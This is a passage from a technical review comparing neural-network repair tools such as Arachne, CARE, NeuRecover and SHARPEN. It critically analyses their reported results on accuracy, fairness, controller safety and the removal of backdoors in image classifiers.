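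The tools also have different aims, since Zhang and Chan designed Apricot to raise overall accuracy. Arachne did worse on that measure, lowering test accuracy in 13 of the 15 repairs, by up to 2.4 percentage points. Over all 15, Arachne lost 0.8 points on average, while Apricot gained 0.2. Apricot's average gain was due to the third CIFAR-10 network, where it gained between 1.2 and 2.3 points.

Sohn and colleagues included a third method, which retrained only the weights that Arachne had selected. It hardly changed the number of targeted errors, and they suggest that a rough loss surface hinders gradient descent but not differential evolution. But in four of the five networks, this method produced the same accuracy to four decimal places for all three types of error. That would be unlikely if the method were responding to the different negative inputs, so the baseline may not have worked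 as intended.

You et al. ran both tools on the same networks and measured the results on unseen test images. When the errors were mixed, Apricot did better on most datasets. The datasets included UTKFace, a collection of face images, and CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images have no colour.

| Dataset | Errors repaired by Arachne | Errors repaired by Apricot | Arachne's time | Apricot's time |
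|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.7% | 74.0% | 1 min | 14 h |
| UTKFace | 1.9% | 20.4% | 1 h 18 min | 135 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 36.9% | 19 min | 227 h |
| CIFAR-10S | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1 min | 147 h |

Fixing more errors did not always make a network better. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 689 of 5,000 test images wrong. Apricot ran for more than nine days and corrected about 254 of them, but broke 268 that had been classified correctly. Arachne corrected about 37 and broke about 37. On MNIST, Apricot corrected about 78 images and broke only 20.

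### Is the gender-classifier repair a fairness repair?

Sohn and colleagues also applied Arachne to a network that labels portraits as male or female. They trained it on Labelled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs in which only 22% of the images show women, and it misclassified women far more often than men. They gave Arachne 18 misclassified images of women and used all the correctly classified images in the same half of the test set as positive inputs. Over 30 attempts, the average error on unseen images changed as follows:

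| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Men | 2.7% | 5.6% |

The initial error for men is uncertain. Elsewhere, Sohn and colleagues report 98.24% test accuracy on men, an error of 1.76%. They also say the error for women is eight times the error for men, which fits 1.76% but not 2.7%. The two figures may come from different parts of the test set. If 1.76% is right, the error for men more than tripled.

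If the unseen half has the same mix as the whole collection, it contains about 150 women and 510 men. In that case, the patched network misclassified two or three fewer women and about 15 more men. Overall error rose from about 5% to 7%.

The patch is a fairness repair if the aim is similar error rates, because it shrank the gap between women and men from 10.5 points to 5.9. But 2.9 points of that 4.6-point reduction came from more errors on men, and only 1.7 from fewer errors on women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "levelling down" when fairness comes from harming all groups, or from lowering the results of better-off groups until they match the worst-off. It argues that researchers in the field do not take the measurements needed to justify this, and proposes judging systems by the harm they cause. If a wrong label locked people out of a service, for example,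 the patch would let in two or three women and lock out 15 men.

Sohn and colleagues defend the repair as a quick way to rebalance a biased network without new photographs. Their argument would be stronger if they had compared Arachne with a simpler adjustment. With only two labels, a developer can lower the score needed to output "female". This also trades errors on women for errors on men, but requires no search through the weights.

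In their last experiment, they trained a network to label tweets about airlines as positive, neutral or negative. They targeted negative tweets that the network mislabelled as neutral, since an airline might miss complaints that way. Arachne reduced these errors on both seen and unseen tweets. The human labellers had been more confident about the tweets Arachne corrected than about those it did not, so some of the remaining errors may be tweets whose correct label is debatable.

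### CARE's fairness results

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on unfair predictions, backdoors and aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the collision-avoidance networks, it cut violations of the chosen safety rules from 100% to under 1% of the sampled cases. For the fairness tests, they trained three small networks, one to predict income from census data, one to assess credit and one to predict whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups in the probability of a favourable prediction.

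| Network | Protected feature | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 88%, 85% |
| Census | age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 88%, 86% |
| Census | gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 88%, 86% |
| Credit | age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit | gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 100%, 100% |
| Bank | age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 92%, 91% |

The gap shrank by 61.9% on average, with reductions ranging from 28% to 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that CARE repaired all the networks, but three of the six gaps remain above their 1% limit. According to the published algorithm, CARE should have reported those three as failures. However, Sun and colleagues deliberately chose a strict limit so that every network would need repair, and they describe 5% as realistic. Under a 5% limit, only three cases needed repair, and CARE succeeded in all three.

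An earlier method, which models the network as a Markov chain and adjusts its most sensitive neurons, reduced the gap by 45.1% on the same networks. It lowered accuracy by 2.2% on average, compared with 1.7% for CARE. Each of CARE's fairness repairs took two to eight minutes on an ordinary dual-core computer.

The credit network's 100% accuracy is suspicious. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and predicting who will repay a loan is difficult, so the figure probably comes from records the network saw in training. If so, the unchanged accuracy does not show that the repair was harmless for new applicants.

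The people in the fairness test were artificial too. Sun and colleagues sampled each feature independently from a normal distribution, which can produce unlikely combinations such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate. Age, education and income are related among real applicants, so the gap between women and men could be larger or smaller for them. Sun and colleagues report only the size of the gap, which could have shrunk because women's chances rose or because men's fell, so levelling down is possible here as well.

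In CARE's fitness function, a larger α protects accuracy but weakens the repair. For the bank network, an α of 0.1 reduced the gap to 0.1%, while 0.9 left it at 3.7%. Above 0.7, the repaired network was more accurate than the original, because the search was also improving accuracy. The census network's accuracy fell from 88% to 83% at an α of 0.2. The credit network's accuracy stayed stable whatever the value, so Sun and colleagues could choose a small α with no apparent drawback.

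### CARE's backdoor results

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on backdoors by training three image classifiers on data that included poisoned examples. A small white square in the bottom right corner of an image then made the network give the attacker's chosen label. The repair cut the attack's success rate from more than 98% to less than 1%, including from 98.1% to zero on traffic signs and from 99.8% to 0.07% on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, falling by 0.03 points for traffic signs and 0.4 for handwritten digits, and rising by 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST. CARE edited only the dense layers and took eight or nine minutes per network.

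These results are impressive, but they do not directly measure what happens when an attacker uses the white square. Sun and colleagues realistically assumed that a defender would not know the trigger, so they used an existing technique to reconstruct one from the network. They acknowledge that the reconstruction does not look exactly like the original, and they also used it to measure the success rate. The figures therefore show that the reconstructed trigger stopped working. The original may have stopped working too, but that needs a separate test, which an experimenter who planted the white square could easily run.

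The search and the final measurement also used the same test images, so a success rate measured on other images could be higher.

The attack's success rate on Fashion-MNIST is also lower than one would expect from a healthy network. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so one test image in ten belongs to the attacker's class. A network that ignored the trigger would still give most of those images that label, for a success rate of nearly 10%. A rate of 0.07% means that either Sun and colleagues left these images out, which they do not mention, or the repaired network avoids the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present, even when that label is correct. CARE's fitness function would reward the second outcome, and accuracy on clean images would not reveal it.

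Sun and colleagues also compared CARE with NNrepair (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021), a tool that calculates new weights with a constraint solver. NNrepair first selects suspicious neurons and weights in one layer. It then treats the changes to those weights as unknowns and uses the solver to look for small values that make the network handle a chosen set of examples correctly. It does this separately for each class and combines the resulting "expert" networks.

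On two networks from NNrepair's evaluation, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, CARE reduced attack success by 99.9% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.5%. NNrepair reduced attack success by 19.3% and lowered accuracy by 5.9%.

Usman and colleagues had reported better results for their tool. They measured how many triggered images got the right label, which is a harder test than avoiding the attacker's label:

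| Network | Accuracy on triggered images, before and after | Change on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4%, 55.9% | −3.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.9%, 19.7% | −0.6 points |

The result for digits is hard to reconcile with the 19.3%. Before the repair, the network labelled 10.4% of triggered images correctly, which is about the share that belonged to the attacker's class. Afterwards it labelled 55.9% correctly, so the repair must have stopped at least 45% of the triggered images from getting the attacker's label. For the average over the two networks to be only 19.3%, the attack on the CIFAR-10 network would have had to become stronger, but accuracy on its triggered images rose slightly. Sun and colleagues probably ran NNrepair with different settings. Usman and colleagues tried several ways of combining the experts and reported the one that did best on the test images,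 so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Even their best result left the digit network wrong on 44% of triggered images and the CIFAR-10 network wrong on 80%.

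## How have later tools changed these methods?

Most tools since the first version of Arachne still choose a few weights and then search for better values, but they change how one or both steps work. NeuRecover uses the network's training history to limit breakages, FairFLRep looks for weights behind the unequal treatment of groups, and SHARPEN uses different methods for both steps. Their tests show improvements over Arachne or CARE, but some of these improvements come from a different fitness function or a longer list of weights rather than better fault localisation.

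### Using the training history

The 2019 version of Arachne chose weights using only the negative inputs, so it could easily pick weights that correct answers also depended on. To avoid this, *NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) compares the network with a copy saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier. Some inputs go from right to wrong over that epoch ("regressed"), and others go from wrong to right ("improved").

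NeuRecover looks for weights that changed a lot in that epoch and matter to the regressed inputs but not to the improved ones. It computes the gradient and the product of weight and activation on each group of inputs, lists the top weights for each measure, and combines the lists:

selected = (B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

The *B* lists rank weights by gradient, the *F* lists by weight times activation, and *W_diff* by how much the weight changed. Suppose B_reg contains weights 1, 2 and 3, F_reg contains 1, 2 and 4, and W_diff contains 1, 2 and 5. Only weights 1 and 2 are on all three lists. If weight 2 is also on both lists for the improved inputs, NeuRecover selects only weight 1.

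The search is still particle swarm optimisation, with two changes. The positive sample consists of the correctly classified inputs with the largest errors, which are closest to being misclassified, instead of a random selection. The fitness function also uses shares of inputs instead of counts:

fitness = (N_patched/|neg| + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + α × (N_intact/|pos| + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

Here a larger α protects the positive inputs, whereas in the 2022 version of Arachne it favours the negative ones.

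Tokui and colleagues trained three types of image network on three datasets, stopping after five or ten epochs, which gave 18 networks. They wrote their own version of the 2019 Arachne for comparison, because no code was public. These are some of the results after ten epochs, with the repair rate first and the break rate second:

| Network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 16.7%, 4.1% | 10.9%, 3.8% | 36.2%, 5.1% |
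| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 8.6%, 8.8% | 18.4%, 38.2% | 13.8%, 6.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 15.1%, 1.3% | 5.7%, 0.5% | 30.8%, 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 7.5%, 1.5% | 26.3%, 20.5% | 19.7%, 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, 8 layers | 13.4%, 1.7% | 9.7%, 0.7% | 45.7%, 1.1% |

NeuRecover had the lower break rate on 12 of the 18 networks and Arachne on the other six. They differed most in their worst cases, where NeuRecover broke 9% of the correct inputs and Arachne 40%. NeuRecover raised accuracy on seven of the networks and Arachne on one. Retraining raised it on all nine ten-epoch networks, but these had room to improve because they had not finished training.

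Much of NeuRecover's advantage comes from its new fitness function. When Tokui and colleagues kept the history-based localisation but used Arachne's fitness function, the break rate on the Fashion-MNIST VGG16 network rose from 1.3% to 14.2% and the repair rate from 15% to 40%. The evidence that using the training history helps is weaker. The break rate rose on seven of nine networks when they stopped excluding weights that matter to the improved inputs, but on only five when they dropped the requirement that a weight had changed a lot.

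A tool can also keep its break rate low by changing very little. When the target was cats labelled as dogs on the CIFAR-10 VGG16 network, NeuRecover repaired 4.6% of the errors and broke 0.5% of the correctly classified inputs, compared with 33.2% and 3.7% for Arachne. Tokui and colleagues argue that this trade-off suits safety-critical products, where engineers have to investigate every new failure even if overall accuracy has gone up.

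The method needs a saved checkpoint, which someone who received the network from a third party may not have. It also learns only from recent mistakes. In the test data, between 7% and 41% of each ten-epoch network's errors had appeared in the last epoch.

### Updating the list of weights, or making it longer

Arachne scores the weights once, on the original network, but the scores change as soon as the search changes the weights. *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a repair method that adapts during the run instead.

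The toy network shows why this could help. For the faded stop sign, Arachne selects only the weight from h₂ to the speed score. Halving that weight corrects the faded sign's classification but makes the network misclassify sign 6, a speed-limit sign with h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.8. If the tool localises again with sign 6 as the negative input, the weight from h₁ to the stop score has a forward impact of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the halved weight. The weight from h₁ therefore joins the Pareto front, although the first localisation had excluded it.

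Li Calsi and colleagues also built DistrRep, which extends Arachne to handle several kinds of error at once. DistrRep repairs each kind separately and then merges the repaired networks into one, according to Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

REPTRAN, which Ishimoto and colleagues built for transformers, differs from Arachne mainly in how many weights it selects for repair. It multiplies Arachne's two scores for each weight by a score for the connected neuron. The neuron's score is high if the neuron is strongly active on misclassified inputs and its activity varies differently on correctly classified and misclassified inputs. REPTRAN then averages the two products and selects the 472 highest-scoring weights, whereas Arachne's Pareto front selected 11. Across 18 kinds of error, REPTRAN repaired 74.7% of the targeted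 test errors on average and broke 1.5% of the correct predictions, compared with 17.1% and 0.2% for Arachne.

Most of this gain comes from the longer list of weights. ArachneW, the variant of Arachne that lets the user choose the number of weights, did almost as well as REPTRAN with 472 weights and slightly better with 944. Ishimoto and colleagues combined the repair rate and the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct into a single score out of 1. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, REPTRAN scored 0.914 and ArachneW 0.908 with 472 weights each. With only 11 weights each, REPTRAN scored 0.494 and ArachneW 0.263, so the neuron score helps when the list is short.

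REPTRAN's fitness function, much like NeuRecover's, divides the score on each set of images by the size of the set, so each image in the smaller set counts for more. For the most frequent confusion on CIFAR-100, the repair data contained 19 negative images and roughly 9,100 positive ones. One correction therefore counts as much as about 480 breakages when the two sets have equal weight (α = 1), and about 4,800 at the default α of 10. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 10 did not significantly change the repair rate or the break rate. On the test images, REPTRAN corrected about 20 of the 21 targeted errors but broke about 80 of the 9,118 correct images.

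### Other kinds of mistake

Arachne needs a correct label for every input and treats each wrong label as a separate mistake. But some defects appear only in comparisons between groups of people. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne to two-class decisions that affect two groups differently, such as women and men.

FairFLRep divides the repair data by group and by whether the network classifies each input correctly. It computes gradient loss and forward impact on each part, emphasizing the misclassified inputs. It then selects the weights in a layer that contribute most to the unfair treatment, and a particle swarm searches for new values for them using a fairness measure the user chooses.

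The choice of fairness measure determines what counts as a defect. Suppose a network shortlists 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for a job. The selection rates differ by 20 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold in US employment guidelines. But if exactly those 30 women and 50 men are qualified, the network makes no errors in either group, and a measure based on error rates shows no defect.

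Openja and colleagues tested the tool on four face-image datasets and four tabular ones. They report that it improved fairness more than existing methods, including Arachne, while preserving accuracy and running faster. Considering fairness in both localisation and search worked better than considering it in only one. They measured the results on data that the repair had not used, a stronger test than CARE's artificially generated people, but levelling down is still possible.

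When a network controls a machine, nobody can say whether a single decision, such as a slight acceleration, was correct. ContrRep, a tool by Lyu and colleagues, therefore tests the whole system by running simulated drives and checking a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. It searches for better weights with differential evolution, using the share of tests that meet the requirement as the fitness.

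They tested it by changing ten random weights in each of four working controllers, two for cruise control and two for fuel control, and then telling the tool which weights to repair. To imitate imperfect localisation, they repeated the test with two or four sound weights added to the list:

| Controller | Tests passed before repair | Faulty weights only | Two sound weights added | Four sound weights added |
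|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 1 | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise 2 | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel 1 | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel 2 | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

The extra weights improved the repair of two of the controllers, apparently because ContrRep uses more candidates when the list is longer, but they worsened the repair of the second fuel controller. Repairing that controller also caused up to 36% of the previously passing tests to fail, because the fitness function gives equal weight to fixing a failing test and breaking a passing one.

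All the original controllers passed every test, so restoring the ten weights would have been a perfect repair. ContrRep often cannot restore them, because it only lets each weight vary between half and double its current value. For example, it cannot undo a planted change that reversed a weight's sign. The improvements must therefore come partly from other values that compensate for the damage.

Each run needed between 250,000 and 350,000 simulated tests. A faster version tries the failed tests in order, starting with those closest to passing, and assumes that the rest will fail once one does. For the passed tests, it assumes that the rest will pass once one does. This cut the simulations to between 40,000 and 175,000 but usually gave a worse repair.

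### Predicting what a repair will fix and break

In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which inputs Arachne would repair and which it would break. These predictions could help a developer decide whether a repair is worth trying before spending hours on it. The classifiers use four measurements of the original network's output: the entropy of the probabilities, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the probability of the right label, and the loss.

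To get examples, they ran Arachne on three image networks, targeting the three most frequent confusions in each. They evaluated the predictors by ROC-AUC, which for repairs is the chance that a randomly chosen repaired input scores higher than a randomly chosen unrepaired one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.768 for repairs and 0.931 for breakages. Arachne tended to repair the network's low-confidence errors and break its low-confidence correct answers. This supports NeuRecover's choice of positive inputs close to being misclassified.

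Two of the four measurements, the cross-entropy loss and the probability of the right label, rank every input identically, because the loss on an input depends only on that probability. Ishimoto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss helps to identify breakages and the probability does not. That difference can only come from how they scaled the values.

The predictors would also raise many false alarms in practice. Ishimoto and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the inputs were breakages. On this data, the breakage predictors caught 91% of the breakages, and 85% of their warnings were right, so they wrongly flagged about 16% of the unbroken inputs. If a patch breaks 100 of 10,000 correct inputs, a predictor with these rates would flag about 91 of the broken inputs and 1,600 of the unbroken ones, so only about one warning in 19 would be right.

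They also pooled the inputs from all nine patches before splitting them at random into training and test data. An image affected by more than one patch could therefore appear in both sets with identical measurements. The results do not show how well the predictors would work on a network that was not in their training data, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to run Arachne.

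The predictions are still useful because a developer could include the inputs most at risk in the positive sample and check them first after the repair. If most errors are confident, collecting more training data may be a better use of time than searching for new weights.

### How SHARPEN locates a backdoor

SHARPEN, the tool in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, changes both steps. It ranks layers and neurons by their Shapley values, or average contributions. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so SHARPEN approximates them with Deep SHAP. For one input, Deep SHAP compares each activation with its values on ordinary reference images and propagates the difference in output back through the network in a single pass.

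To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN computes these contributions for the same triggered image in two networks, the backdoored one and a clean copy from before the attack. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its two contributions, and a layer's score is the average of those differences. Suppose a layer has three neurons that contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the clean network and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in the backdoored one. The differences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so the layer scores 0.3 and the first neuron ranks highest.

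SHARPEN selects the layers with the highest scores and then the top neurons in them. In a convolutional layer, it traces a suspicious activation to the filter that produced it, and then to the weights in that filter that contributed most. In one example, a weight of 0.73 receives an input of 1.62 and adds about 1.18 to the activation, which makes the weight a candidate for repair.

Averaging contributions over a layer favours layers with few activations. The contributions in every layer add up to roughly the same total, because they all account for the same output. In a standard VGG16 network, one of the last convolutional layers has 100,352 activations and a large fully connected layer has 4,096, so the average contribution in the convolutional layer is about 24 times smaller, other things being equal. In SHARPEN's case study, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores, perhaps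 partly because they are small.

The need for a clean copy is a bigger limitation. The experimenters had one because they trained each network normally for 100 epochs and then added the backdoor in ten more. A user with a clean copy could go back to it instead of repairing the backdoored network, and the experiments suggest that this would often be better. For traffic signs, an ordinary version of the network was 99% accurate, while the three backdoored versions were between 86% and 94% accurate after SHARPEN repaired them.

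A user might still need the repair if the later training also taught the network something valuable, such as new types of sign, and the data needed to repeat that training safely is no longer available. The clean copy would have to be an earlier version of the faulty network, since SHARPEN compares the two neuron by neuron. The user would also need images containing the trigger, which defenders often don't have.

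What SHARPEN compares is less clear when there was no attack during training. An unfair network, for example, usually has no earlier fair version. The paper describes the method in general terms as contrasting inputs that violate a property with inputs that do not, but its printed algorithm always requires a clean network.

### A search that learns how weights vary together

For the second step, SHARPEN uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws a group of candidate changes from a normal distribution, ranks them by the objective and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also updates the covariance matrix, which describes how the weights vary together, so that later candidates more often combine changes that worked well together.

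The toy network classifies the faded stop sign correctly only if the weight from h₁ to the stop score is more than 1.75 times the weight from h₂ to the speed score. Both weights start at 1. Suppose the three best candidates change them by (+0.5, −0.2), (+0.7, −0.3) and (+0.6, −0.1). CMA-ES moves the centre of its search towards the average of these changes, (+0.6, −0.2). Measured from the original weights, the two changes have a correlation of −0.94, so CMA-ES becomes more likely to raise the first weight and lower the second in the same candidate. Particle swarm optimisation, by contrast, normally draws separate random numbers for each weight in each particle.

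The matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. It has 210 distinct entries for 20 weights and about two million for 2,000, so SHARPEN has to narrow the search first. SHARPEN's search starts from the original network, while Arachne's starts from random values.

CMA-ES minimises a weighted sum of four parts:

- the violation of the property, such as the attack's success rate, relative to its initial value
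- the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, which counts as zero if accuracy rises
- the difference between the repaired network's activations on faulty inputs and the original network's activations on ordinary ones, also relative to its initial value
- the sum of the squared changes to the weights

For backdoors, the first part also includes accuracy on clean images, so accuracy counts twice. The example settings give the separate accuracy term a weight of 20. Within the first part, clean accuracy has a weight of 40 and attack success a weight of 5. If the first part has a weight of 1 and adds 40 times the error rate to 5 times the attack's success rate, then, ignoring the activations, removing the backdoor from the VGG13 network would justify losing only about two points of accuracy. This limit is much stricter than Arachne's default, under which one correction can outweigh nine breakages.

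### SHARPEN against the older tools

The SHARPEN experiments reran several older tools on the same networks. The backdoor tests used three kinds of trigger: a patch of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. This table averages the results over the three triggers and includes APRNN, a formal repair tool. The changes are relative, so a drop in attack success rate from 80% to 40% appears as −50%.

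| Network | Tool | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | SHARPEN | −98.7% | −1.0% | 32 s |
| | CARE | −97.9% | −5.8% | 509 s |
| | APRNN | −96.9% | −3.8% | 315 s |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | SHARPEN | −99.97% | +4.7% | 28 s |
| | CARE | −94.4% | −4.3% | 589 s |
| | APRNN | −99.5% | −21.7% | 189 s |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | SHARPEN | −91.9% | −5.3% | 181 s |
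| | CARE | −0.8% | −2.2% | 39,867 s |
| | APRNN | −83.6% | −0.5% | 1,447 s |

On VGG16, CARE ran for about 11 hours and achieved almost nothing. It spent 86% of that time on localisation because it tests neurons one at a time on many inputs, whereas Deep SHAP scores them all in one pass. CARE's own backdoor experiments examined only the dense layers. If the rerun also included the convolutional layers, that would explain some of the extra time. SHARPEN's times exclude training the clean copy.

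These backdoor tests are more convincing than CARE's original ones because they use the actual trigger instead of a reconstruction and measure attack success on images that the repair did not use. They also leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class.

SHARPEN's repairs reportedly lower accuracy by less than 2% in typical cases, but removing the pixel patch from VGG16 lowered it by 11.3%, from 90.7% to about 80.4%. With the example settings, the search should have rejected a repair that lost this much accuracy on the repair data, so either the settings were different for this network or much of the loss appeared only on other images.

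The SHARPEN paper reports that INNER, a tool that uses probes to find faulty neurons, raised the accuracy of one traffic-sign network by 19.86%. This is impossible, because the network started at 86.9% and would have ended at 104%. The error affects the paper's main claim, that SHARPEN leads INNER by 10.56 points on a score that adds the reduction in attack success to the change in accuracy. If the figure is only missing a minus sign, CARE becomes the closest competitor and SHARPEN's lead grows to about 14.5 points.

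The test on adversarial inputs used images altered with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker. SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 95.0% on VGG13 and 99.8% on ResNet18, with accuracy losses below 1%. CARE was second, with reductions of 90.1% and 96.2% and accuracy losses of about 2%. The images had fooled the original network, and the experiment did not test new ones that an attacker could generate with access to the repaired network.

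The fairness experiments used small networks for income and credit decisions. SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78.1% on average and accuracy by 1.8%. The next best tool was IDNN, which freezes the outputs of faulty neurons instead of changing their weights. It reduced unfairness by 68.4% and accuracy by 4.0%.

### Which part of SHARPEN matters?

To test the localisation, the experimenters repaired the same number of neurons chosen at random or from the bottom of the ranking:

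| Reduction in the defect | Top neurons | Random neurons | Bottom neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial inputs, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness, census data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

The choice of neurons clearly matters, especially in the image network. In the small census network, repairing even randomly chosen neurons removed more than a third of the unfairness. Shapley values selected better neurons than random choice did, but this does not show that they are better than gradients or CARE's interventions. Testing that would require running the same search on the neurons that each method selects.

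Selecting 20 neurons gave the best result for one VGG13 backdoor. Selecting fewer apparently left out some neurons necessary for the repair, and selecting more gave the search too many values to adjust.

CMA-ES seems less important than the choice of neurons. When the experimenters replaced it with RACOS, an algorithm that samples from a shrinking region around good candidates, the average reduction in unfairness rose from 78.1% to 87.4%, while the accuracy loss rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. They prefer CMA-ES because it preserves more accuracy, but RACOS scores higher on the measure they use to compare SHARPEN with other tools (84.4 versus 76.2).

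## Does fault localisation find the right weights?

Unless experimenters plant a fault themselves, they usually have to judge a localisation method indirectly, by its consistency or by whether changing the weights it selects repairs the network better than changing others. The Arachne and CARE papers report several of these tests. Arachne is far better than chance at finding a planted fault, and both tools usually repair more by changing the weights they select than by changing random ones. But changing the selected weights can repair a network well even if those weights did not cause the fault, and experiments on language models suggest that the place where a network stores a piece of information is not necessarily the best place to change it.

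### One planted weight

In 2022, Sohn and colleagues altered one weight at a time in their networks for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs. They picked a random weight from any layer, provided the gradient of the output with respect to it was above average. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the weight until the network's behaviour changed on at least 0.1% of the test images. The change could be a new error or a new correct answer. They ranked all the weights by suspicion to see where the altered one ranked, and repeated the test 30 times.

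The reported measure is ROC-AUC. When only one weight has been altered, this is the share of the other weights that rank below it. The score is 1 if the altered weight ranks first and averages 0.5 if the ranking is random.

| Network | Images affected | Full method | Gradient loss alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
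| German traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Even with scores this high, many weights rank above the altered one because the networks are so large. The Fashion-MNIST network has 79,400 weights, so a score of 0.9945 leaves about 437 of them above the altered weight on average, and Arachne changes only about eight. Gradient loss alone leaves about 6,060 above it, so adding forward impact helped a great deal, though perhaps not enough to get the altered weight onto the repair list. The CIFAR-10 network probably has between 2 and 8 million weights, depending on whether it shrinks the image after the first layer, so a score of 0.9947 leaves roughly 11,000 to 44,000 above the altered one.

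The average may also make the method look worse than it is. If the altered weight came first in 29 of the 30 Fashion-MNIST runs and about 13,100th in the other, the average would still be 0.9945. Sohn and colleagues do not report how often the altered weight was on the Pareto front, which a developer would want to know because Arachne can repair only the weights on the front. Their test also requires a complete ranking, whereas the tool only separates the front from the rest.

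They chose the weight in a way that favours their method. Gradient loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the error, so weights with a large output gradient tend to have a large gradient loss too. Suppose 30% of the weights have an above-average output gradient, and the output gradient and gradient loss rank the weights in the same order. A weight drawn from that 30% would then score 0.85 on average even if nobody had altered it. The 0.48 of a random order is therefore too low a baseline for the scores of the full method and of gradient loss.

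The noise is also very large. In a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, as in the Fashion-MNIST network, a common rule for initial weights gives them a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 can make the altered weight 20 times as large as its neighbours. Forward impact includes the weight's value, so the alteration itself tends to raise the weight's ranking. Ordinary errors need not involve such an outlier. Kim and colleagues make the related criticism that tests that add noise to trained weights are quick to run but do not imitate faults that occur in practice.

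Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that errors normally arise from several weights acting together, each with a smaller effect than the one they altered. They therefore find the result on Fashion-MNIST encouraging, since the altered weight affected the fewest images there and the full method beat gradient loss by the widest margin. This is a reasonable argument for using both scores. The traffic-sign test could not separate the two methods, because a weight that affects nearly 5% of the images is easy to find with either.

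A planted fault, like the error on the faded stop sign, can have more than one correct repair. If someone doubles the toy network's weight from h₂ to the speed score, doubling the weight from h₁ to the stop score restores every sign's original label, because both scores are then twice what they were. A localisation method that picked the weight from h₁ would fail the planted-fault test, even though changing that weight can repair the network with no side effects on the labels.

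### Bugs in training programs

Researchers also know the location of many bugs in training programs, because a developer found and fixed them. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) collected 109 buggy models from Stack Overflow, with faults such as a missing layer or a wrong activation function (the function a neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs). Its tool, deepmufl, makes many small changes to each layer of the trained network, such as halving a neuron's weights, and tests every changed network on inputs that the original got right and wrong. A layer is suspicious if changing it mostly affects the inputs that the original got wrong.

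In one example, a small network must decide whether three lengths form a triangle, and it gets only two of six test cases right. Replacing the activation function in the output layer changes the result for three of the four failing cases and neither of the passing ones. Every change to the first layer affects only passing cases. The tool therefore ranks the output layer first, and correcting its activation function raises accuracy from 33% to 67%.

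Deepmufl ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of the 109 bugs in the collection, while the best earlier tool detected 30. When it tried only a random half of the changes, it took half the time and still found 49. Deepmufl measures whether changing a component affects the failures more than the successes, which is information that a repair tool needs. But these models have only a few layers, so picking the right layer is much easier than picking the right weight out of 79,400.

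Kim and colleagues compared five localisation methods on their 22 buggy programs, 13 with planted bugs and nine from Stack Overflow. One of the five was GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, which they simply asked to list the likely faults. They measured recall, the share of a program's known faults that a method names. They then measured it again, accepting any of the alternative fixes they had found:

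| Method | Recall, known fix only | Recall, alternative fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

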